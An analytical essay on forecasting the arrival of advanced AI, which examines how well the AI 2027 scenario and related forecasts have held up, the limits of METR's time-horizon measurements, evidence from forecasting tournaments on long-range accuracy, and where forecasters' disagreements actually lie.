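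The speed-up of AI research is harder to check. When the forecasters wrote the scenario, METR hadn't yet published its experiment with AI tools from early 2025, in which programmers took longer when they could use AI. The forecasters later decided that the scenario's starting value was too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the speed-up rises from 1.2 to 1.4 in the scenario but from 1.0 to 1.2 in reality. Judged by level, reality has made no progress, because it has only reached the scenario's starting point, but judged by growth, it is exactly on schedule. The forecasters compared levels, which is harsher but also fairer if the level determines how soon AI can speed up its own development. A very low pace on this measure therefore doesn't necessarily mean a very low rate of improvement.

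Forecasters who grade themselves also have to decide what counts as close. The scenario had Chinese AIs about six months behind OpenBrain's best. In one version of its August post, the group reports a gap of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index and calls the prediction basically right. In another version, it reports four months and gives the same verdict, adding that the index probably understates the gap. Either verdict is defensible, but a test that accepts both four and seven months is loose. The group published its misses and its spreadsheet, so critics can work out their own grades. One reader thought the grading was too generous about biological weapons. The group had counted that prediction as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels, but Anthropic had done so because it couldn't rule out the danger, which is weaker evidence than finding it.

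A grader can reduce this freedom by writing down the standards first. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a different forecast, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which expected AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to grade. It lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict. Nathan Delisle audited the essay's growth calculations driver by driver in June 2025.

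### When the measure gives out

Even a fair grader can't check a forecast without a working test, and AI systems have become too capable for several of the tests used to measure them. In May 2026, METR said its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June, it published three incompatible values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and considered none of them robust.

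The difficulty comes from the way METR calculates a horizon. It fits a curve to an AI's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. When an AI succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the crossing lies beyond the data. Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours and the odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. The 50% horizon is then eight hours multiplied by the odds of success on those tasks:

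| Successes on ten eight-hour tasks | Odds | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 12 hours |
| 8 | 4 | 32 hours |
| 9 | 9 | 72 hours |

Going from eight successes to nine more than doubles the horizon. A flawed task or a dispute about whether the AI cheated could therefore change the result as much as several months of progress would.

METR can still report a lower limit. A limit of "at least 16 hours" refutes a forecast of ten hours, but it can't distinguish 20 hours from 200. The predictions for the end of 2026 are above that limit. At the scenario's speed, the AI Futures Project's older model implies an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, and its newer model implies about a year. A forecaster would need much longer tasks to check either prediction. Even then, the same result could be ahead of one model's forecast and far behind the other's.

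Testers could use tasks that are easier to build and score, but they would be measuring something different. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected horizons on easily checked programming tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He later estimated that they were about 20 times as long, and thought well over 100 times was plausible. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, he thought horizons were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. If the 20-fold estimate is right, a forecaster who switched from METR's tasks to the easily checked ones would see the horizon double more than four times without any change in AI. To connect the two series, testers would have to run the same AIs on both sets of tasks, preferably while the old set still gave usable measurements.

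The alternative is to change measures, as the AI Futures Project did when it made coding uplift its preferred anchor. The blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. It proposed using perplexity to monitor the pace of AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower value is better. Unlike a benchmark, it doesn't run out of hard questions. But a forecaster would still have to estimate what a given improvement means for research or programming, and companies would have to use the same text for their figures to be comparable.

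### The acceleration estimate of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR published an attempt to directly measure the pace of AI development at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that its AI development, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI.

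Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this result to revise their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland's group took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches an 80% share on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. They estimated that this put reality five months ahead of AI 2027, whereas in August they had put it behind.

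The new figure of 1.7 isn't directly comparable with the scenario's figures, because it covers all AI progress, including the part that comes from more computing power, while the scenario's figures cover only software research. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gave the scenario's speed-up as 1.5 in early 2026, and it reaches 1.9 by the end of the year. At Epoch AI's growth rates, software provides a little under half of all AI progress, so multiplying its speed by 1.9 would multiply the overall pace by only about 1.4. The measured 1.7 is therefore well ahead of the scenario, even though it is lower than 1.9.

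It was also far outside the group's expectations. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had given median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). By November, all three thought even the next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

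To recalculate the later milestones, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in many of the remaining futures. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Filtering revises all the parts together consistently, but the futures come from a model that has just failed, and the few that fit may do so for the wrong reasons. The group had several hypotheses about what had gone wrong but no firm conclusion.

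The measurement could also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration from 1.3 to 3. At the same 80% share, AI would have contributed between 1.2 and 2.4. At the bottom of that range, the August model might need little correction. Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish described as proprietary and useful to competitors. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

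The size of the revision also raises doubts about how the forecasters had handled earlier evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the new forecasts but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought people should have made many of these updates months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing faster progress inside their companies. Forecasters had reason to discount those claims because the companies had an interest in sounding advanced. But they could have decided beforehand how much to discount them and revised their dates a little with each announcement, instead of waiting for METR.

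## Does accuracy in the near term carry over to the long term?

When the early parts of a forecast come true, people tend to trust the rest of it more. The pace calculation for *AI 2027* relies on early results in the same way, because it applies the speed of the first months to every later one. People also give more weight to what a forecaster says about 2045 if that person was right about 2025. But a model's early success doesn't prove that its author has any general skill, and even a skilled forecaster can have a bad model of the distant future.

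### The case for doubt

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, imagine two people forecasting in 1997 whether North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. One gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving that long, and a 90% chance of getting the weapons if it does. The other reverses these probabilities, so both arrive at 18%. By 2005, the regime had survived for eight years without testing a weapon, so the second forecaster would have looked much better. But North Korea tested one in 2006, so the forecaster who was right about the near-term part, survival, was badly wrong about the weapons.

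AI forecasts can fail like this because different factors matter in different periods. In the AI Futures Model, AI's research taste matters mainly after coding is automated, so a forecaster could be right about every year until then and still know nothing useful about the next stage. Spending on chips could also match a forecast exactly until 2030 and then reach a financial limit that hadn't affected earlier spending.

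People who forecast well one year ahead may not forecast well thirty years ahead, because the two tasks may take different skills. Following the news closely and remembering how slowly most things change helps with a one-year forecast, while a thirty-year forecast requires judging which trends will break.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a case where the ranking of forecasters reverses as they predict further ahead, though the forecasters were language models. They asked 28 models to predict quantities in a simulated strategy game, such as a civilization's population or treasury. More capable models were more accurate at the shortest distance but less accurate at the longest, with the rank correlation between capability and accuracy falling from +0.67 to −0.42. The more capable models recognized fast growth and extended it further, so they missed by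 more when a war or a collapse ended it. The correlation reversed similarly for weekly measles figures from 1928 to 1962, from +0.64 two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks.

The reversal depended on the kind of question. The more capable models did better even at long range when they gave probabilities for yes-or-no questions about the game. They also stayed ahead on artificial data that grew linearly before crashing. People may not share the models' weakness, but a forecaster who extends fast growth in AI risks the same error.

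Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who expect AGI to transform society and people who don't are divided mostly by their views of history and how far ahead they look, and hardly by the technology itself. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, holds that each technology eventually levels off but that its successors keep overall progress exponential. He could keep that belief even if language models stopped improving next year.

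### What early results can rule out

The best reply is that early results can count against a model whether or not they count against its author. For example, the fastest of titotal's six curves for the time horizon has already failed, but this doesn't count against titotal, who never endorsed it.

How much evidence against one model changes a distant forecast depends on what the others predict. Suppose a forecaster thinks two models are equally likely to be right. The fast one gives a 70% chance of AGI by 2040 and the slow one gives 20%, so the forecaster's probability is 45%. Then something happens that was four times as likely under the fast model as under the slow one. The forecaster should now give the fast model an 80% chance of being right, which raises the probability of AGI by 2040 to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%, or 60%. Even overwhelming evidence for the fast model couldn't raise it above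 70%, because that model leaves a 30% chance of no AGI by 2040.

If the two models make the same predictions until 2030 and differ only afterwards, nothing that happens before 2030 can help the forecaster choose between them. The reply therefore works against models that make distinctive near-term predictions, but it doesn't answer the doubters' point about untested drivers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

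The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) partly to find out whether short-range accuracy is linked to long-range beliefs. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, made their forecasts between June and October 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by mid-2025.

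Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
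| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would give about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But all four resulted from the same few years of progress in language models. If that progress counts as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

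The Olympiad question may also make the forecasters look worse than they were. It asked what year AI would win gold, so it could have been resolved by 2025 only if AI won early. Events that happen after a very short wait have, almost by definition, come sooner than expected. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes the same selection bias in Metaculus forecasts, where half of the scored forecasts covered less than 118 days.

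Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

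Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm.

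### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute then compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

So nobody can settle the argument about those risks by siding with the participants who have been more accurate so far. That matters because the estimates were far apart. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%.

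The result doesn't show that skill fails to carry over. Nobody knows yet who was right about 2100, so the institute could only compare forecasters' near-term accuracy with their long-term estimates. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 3%. Skilled forecasters answer between 2% and 4%, while unskilled ones answer between 0.5% and 20%, half of them too low and half too high. The skilled forecasters are generally much closer to the best estimate, but both groups have a median of 3%, and the correlation between skill and the estimate is about zero.

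With only 38 questions, luck also has a large effect on the scores, which hides any real correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that comes from skill)

If the true correlation between skill and a risk estimate were 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill, the institute should expect to observe a correlation of 0.15, which is 0.3 times the square root of a quarter. With 169 people, that is roughly the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant, so the institute would miss the real correlation about half the time. Questions with related answers make this worse, because someone who happened to be optimistic about language models in 2022 gained on several questions at once.

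For AGI dates, the larger problem is that the institute tested beliefs about danger, and people who expect AGI in the same year can still disagree widely about how dangerous it will be. Forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks could be good evidence about the date even if it doesn't show who is right about the danger.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a similar comparison from a survey about conscious computers. Respondents tried to predict their peers' answers to two questions, and their accuracy was mostly unrelated to their own views. Four of about 50 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The more accurate respondents showed some tendency to expect faster growth in the number of digital minds. But predicting peers' answers is a different skill from predicting events.

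### What older forecasts can teach

A more direct test would use forecasts whose dates have passed. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Open Philanthropy, 2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for such evidence and found it difficult to learn much from forecasts made ten or more years ahead.

Many long-range forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but sources differ on what counts as a city and don't always have figures for that year. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can tell how confident they were. There was usually no simple rule to compare the forecasts with. Often there was also no plan to check them, which gave forecasters little reason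 to be careful.

Muehlhauser also commissioned a study of more than 400 old forecasts, but its scoring was flawed because it treated each one as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in registered employment at 55.2% in 1990. The actual figure was only 3.3 percentage points higher, at 58.5%, but the study counted the forecast as wrong because the share had first reached 55% in 1985. Converting a missed value into a number of years, as forecasters do when they grade AI predictions by pace, can create similar errors.

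The record of shorter-range forecasts that Muehlhauser examined is more encouraging. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, forecasts for the next one or two years explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and forecasts that mostly looked three to five years ahead explained about 13%. Muehlhauser had expected a larger drop, given the common claim that expert accuracy declines toward chance after five years. In the Good Judgment Project, the tournament team led by Tetlock and Mellers, superforecasters were about as good at picking the more likely answer a year before a question closed as they were four months before. Ordinary forecasters were no better than chance a year ahead.

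Comparing the accuracy of short-range and long-range forecasts can also be misleading. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* analyses more than 47,000 predictions from the website PredictionBook using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Predictions for less than a year ahead averaged 0.162, while those for more than five years ahead averaged 0.140. This is probably because people ask different questions about the distant future, many of which have an easy "no" as the answer, rather than because the distant future is easier to predict.

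### Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock's team avoided this problem by asking about the same countries over several time spans. In 1988 and 1997, they asked forecasters for the probability that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they also asked 40 questions about changes to borders and breakaway regions. They chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a fair chance of predicting them. Only 13 forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country.

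The table gives average Brier scores. The "base rate" rule always predicts a probability equal to how often the change actually happened, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
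| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five, so there is more to get wrong. Comparing forecasters' errors with the base rate's accounts for this. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was about a third of the base rate's at ten years and half at 25. On borders, where expertise made no difference, forecasters' errors were about two-thirds of the base rate's at five and ten years, but about seven-eighths at 25.

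Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear experts did well because they knew a few lasting causes, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme and felt its existence was under threat. If so, their skill carried over because the same causes mattered throughout. They also report that accuracy fell more slowly for people who had done better early on.

These results are weaker evidence that near-term accuracy carries over to the long term than they seem to be, because the early and late results overlap. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so anyone who had predicted this in 1997 was scored as correct at 5, 10 and 25 years. Only one country in the data, North Korea, became a nuclear power more than ten years after the forecasts, and only for the 13 people asked in 1988, four of whom were experts. The rest of the later evidence concerns countries that didn't build weapons.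 Borders changed in four more cases between the tenth and twenty-fifth years, and forecasters lost most of their lead over the base rate in that period.

The study also covered nuclear war. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance of it within 25 years at 11%, compared with 18% for the others. The experts scored better because no war happened, but if one had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than everyone else. The two groups' averages were close over longer periods, at 29% and 30% over 50 years and 40% and 42% over 100 years, so knowing which group had been more accurate doesn't help in choosing a long-range estimate. The experts' averages also imply that they thought war nearly twice as likely in the second 25 years as in the first.

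Sceptics can still attribute the nuclear result to a lucky choice of topic and period, and optimists can attribute the border result to hurried forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues want both sides to state their predictions before the next study. In their example, sceptics expect expertise to make no difference beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, while optimists expect a difference of 0.2, give or take 0.15. The nuclear experts' advantage was 0.4, which would greatly surprise these sceptics but only mildly surprise the optimists.

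### What forecasters can test before AGI arrives

No comparable record exists for AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the field for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models mainly drafted and researchers checked. They conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to assess calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They see predictive value in some inputs, including trends in compute, and recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones and regular comparisons of influential models with what happens.

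They also advise governments to decide in advance which events should lead planners to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. Two such events would be AI completing software projects of several weeks without help and more than half of AI research becoming substantially automated. Planners can use these triggers without deciding whose track record to trust.

Evidence about human forecasters should improve in 2030, when the next group of XPT questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The institute plans to test whether forecasters who were accurate over three years are also accurate over five to eight. To avoid the overlap in the nuclear study, it would need to score the forecasters separately on events after 2025.

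## What forecasters agree on when their headline forecasts differ

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task was November 2028. A few months earlier, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave 2050 for AGI. Forecasters this far apart may still agree about most of what will happen before either date, but anyone comparing their forecasts first has to check that they are forecasting the same thing.

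### Differences that aren't disagreements

Kokotajlo's milestone requires more skill than the survey's AGI, but an AI company could reach it with a very expensive system that it never sells. The Forecasting Research Institute required AGI to be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If the first AI with the skills for both definitions cost 40 times as much as human labour, and the price halved every year, the survey's date would come at least three years after Kokotajlo's. That gap would exist even if he and the panelists agreed exactly about how AI's skills will improve.

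Each date also depends on a condition that makes it earlier. The survey's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. An overall probability of 50% therefore requires a conditional probability of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057.

Kokotajlo's date applies only if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. If he saw a one-in-four chance of a deliberate slowdown lasting decades, he would need a conditional probability of 67% (0.5 / 0.75) to reach 50% overall. If his forecast reached 67% in 2031, the dates with both conditions removed would be 26 years apart instead of 21, so clearing up such differences doesn't always bring forecasters closer together.

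### One model, two dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland are easier to compare because they forecast the same milestones with the same model. In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. But their views of recent progress were very similar, with estimates of 4 and 4.5 months for the doubling time of the 80% time horizon.

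METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month. Suppose that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon then has to grow by

log₂(2,000 / 3.1) = 9.3 doublings

These take 37 months at Kokotajlo's rate and 42 months at Lifland's, so the difference in doubling time explains only about five months of the two-year gap.

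The required horizon explains more. The group's two estimates were one year, which was Kokotajlo's, and 125 years, which must therefore have been Lifland's. Going from one year to 125 takes another seven doublings. If doublings stay at 4.5 months, that adds 31 months, which is more than the whole gap. But both forecasters expect doublings to get faster. If each takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

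first doubling × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

Lifland's median for r in the group's older model was 0.92. The table uses that value for both forecasters, counts from April 2026, and changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's: 4-month doubling time, one-year horizon required | 27 | July 2028 |
| Doubling time raised to 4.5 months | 30 | October 2028 |
| Required horizon raised to 125 years | 42 | October 2029 |
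| Lifland's published median | About 50 | Mid-2030 |

This calculation leaves out most of the real model, including AI's help with research, but comes close to Kokotajlo's date. It also explains about 15 of the 24 months between the two medians, 11 of which come from the required horizon. The other nine months probably come mostly from Lifland's adjustments outside the model. In December, those adjustments had made his median more than a year later, while Kokotajlo mostly followed the model.

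Both forecasters expect doublings to get faster, which hides some of their disagreement. If both expected steady doubling, with their other inputs unchanged, their forecasts would be three years apart instead of 15 months.

In August, the AI Futures Project gave most weight to coding uplift instead of the time horizon, and the two forecasters' dates moved slightly further apart, to November 2027 and January 2030. The dates should have moved closer together if the required horizon had been the only serious disagreement. Different assumptions about government policy can't explain the gap, because by then both forecasters were assuming the fastest feasible progress.

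Lifland and Kokotajlo still differ on how fast uplift is growing, with Lifland thinking it was growing more slowly than the surveys suggested. They also differ on how far to trust a model they built together. Lifland moves its date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes, while Kokotajlo barely changes it. This disagreement is as much about forecasting as about AI, and no new measurement of AI would directly settle it.

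Kokotajlo and Lifland agree more closely on some inputs for the period after automated coding than on others. In August, both put the best researchers' advantage over the median researcher at about fourfold, but they differed on how quickly AI's research taste improves, which Kokotajlo put at 3 on the model's scale and Lifland at 2.3. Lifland had raised his estimate from 2.1 after seeing the early results of P-Zero Research's evaluation, which closed about a fifth of the gap.

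METR's estimate of the pace of development at Anthropic had a larger effect in November. Both forecasters then expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so their medians for that milestone were at most about a year apart.

### A panel that agrees about 2026

The 2050 date for AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since the summer of 2025. In the same survey, the institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The table gives each group's median forecasts and the doubling times they imply, counting each year as ending in December.

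| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Implied doubling time during 2026 | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Year an AI first reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Implied doubling time after 2026 | 39 months | 20 months | 93 months |

If each group had extended its own forecast for 2026, all three would have expected eight-hour tasks between September and December 2027. The nine-year gap between the superforecasters' and the public's forecasts therefore comes almost entirely from how sharply they expect progress to slow. The implied rates are rough because they combine medians from separate questions, and some respondents may not have compared their answers. But even the superforecasters' dates imply that progress will be almost three times slower after 2026.

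On May 8, near the end of the survey, METR published its result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. That was above the public's forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two groups' forecasts. Even at the groups' own pace of one doubling every seven or eight months, the horizon would reach six or seven hours by the end of December. All three groups had probably been too cautious, so the result doesn't show whose later date is better.

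The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a similar mistake from late 2025. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was only five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The result still shows that the 2026 forecast was too low, but it is weak evidence of a sudden jump in ability.

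People can also agree on a number for opposite reasons. In the same survey, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, compared with 36 in 2024. The median superforecaster expected 86, a statistically indistinguishable figure. But in their written explanations, some panelists attributed the building boom and the high value of AI companies to a financial bubble, while others expected better AI agents to bring in much more revenue. A stock-market crash would confirm the first view and surprise people who held the second, and their forecasts for 2030 might then differ.

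### Disagreement about the economy

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) measured how much each part of a forecast contributes to disagreement. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They wanted to know whether people who disagree about AI's effect on the economy disagree about AI or about economics. Cunningham (2025) had argued that the disagreement was mainly about how fast AI would improve.

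The forecasts used three scenarios for how capable AI might be by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that would take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. They also forecast economic growth and other outcomes, both overall and for each scenario.

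For some outcomes, respondents gave a range as well as a best guess. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's overall forecast and another to the forecast for the rapid scenario. From these and the person's probability for that scenario, they calculated what the person must expect if progress is slow or moderate. They then pooled everyone's distributions and split the total variance into four parts:

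total variance = individual uncertainty within scenarios + disagreement within scenarios + individual uncertainty between scenarios + disagreement between scenarios

"Within scenarios" refers to what happens to the economy at a given level of AI, and "between scenarios" to which level AI reaches. Here are some of the economists' results:

| Outcome | Uncertainty within | Disagreement within | Uncertainty between | Disagreement between |
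|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts comes from the uncertainty that individual economists expressed about their own forecasts. Of the variance due to disagreement between economists about growth in 2030, 98% comes from different views about the effects of a given level of AI, and only 2% from different views about how fast AI will improve. The standard deviation is about 0.6 percentage points of annual growth for disagreement about effects, and less than 0.1 for disagreement about AI's progress.

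The second figure is so small partly because economists expected growth to be similar in all the scenarios. Their median forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If two economists at those quartiles agreed that rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts would differ by only 0.13 points. The same disagreement about AI would matter far more to someone who expected rapid progress to raise growth to 30% a year.

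The method also treats slow and moderate AI progress as one scenario, so economists who disagree only about which of the two is more likely will seem to disagree about AI's economic effects. The quartiles of the economists' probabilities for slow progress were 17% and 60%. Moving those 43 percentage points from moderate to slow lowers expected growth by about 0.26 points. The spread that the method attributes to disagreement about effects is much larger, with about 0.8 points between its quartiles if that spread follows a bell curve. The main finding therefore holds for 2030, but the true share of disagreement that is about AI progress is larger than 2%.

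The 2050 results are harder to interpret because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, and respondents could disagree completely about the 20 years after that. If one economist expected AI progress to stop in 2030 and another expected it to continue, the method would count this as disagreement about AI's effects. Some of the 39.7% for the labour force in 2050 may therefore be disagreement about AI progress.

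Karger and colleagues also give reasons for caution. Each scenario combined mental and physical abilities, so two people could choose the same one while imagining different AIs. Between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, implied an impossible distribution for the slow and moderate scenarios, and the researchers left those answers out. The sample may also have contained few people with extreme views about AI.

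However, a comparison with LEAP supports their conclusion. In February 2026, LEAP panelists gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than this study's respondents did, but the two groups' economic forecasts were almost the same. If economic forecasts depended mainly on expectations for AI, the LEAP panelists' forecasts should have been higher too.

People who disagree about the date of AGI necessarily disagree about AI's progress, but they may still make similar economic forecasts. A person's AGI date may therefore be a poor guide to how they expect AI to affect jobs or growth.

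### The years after powerful AI

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can agree that powerful AI is coming. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an "adversarial collaboration", in which people with opposing views work together to find the source of their disagreement. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and in video calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

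The participants barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants didn't attribute these changes to the arguments. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

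Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about what happens after AI becomes this powerful. The sceptics thought some tasks would still need people, and some thought an AI would need strong physical abilities to do so much harm. The groups also disagreed about how often AIs would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their agreement about powerful AI also leaves room for large differences in timing. Two people can both give it a 90% chance by 2100 while one expects it in the 2030s and the other in the 2080s.

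Rosenberg and colleagues looked for the most useful near-term questions by using value of discrimination, which is how much two forecasters should expect a question's answer to narrow their disagreement. For the median pair of opponents, one of the best questions would narrow a 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points. Even if such questions were independent and each closed the same share of the remaining gap, halving the gap would take about 13 of them.

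There may be no stronger question, because a single answer can close most of a large gap only if the two sides agree on what the event would mean and disagree sharply about whether it will happen. Suppose both would put the risk at 25% if an event happened and at 0.1% if it didn't, but one thinks the event almost certain and the other almost impossible. Learning whether it happened would settle their argument. But if both give the event a 20% chance, any disagreement about the risk must come from different views of what the event would mean, and learning whether it happened wouldn't settle that.

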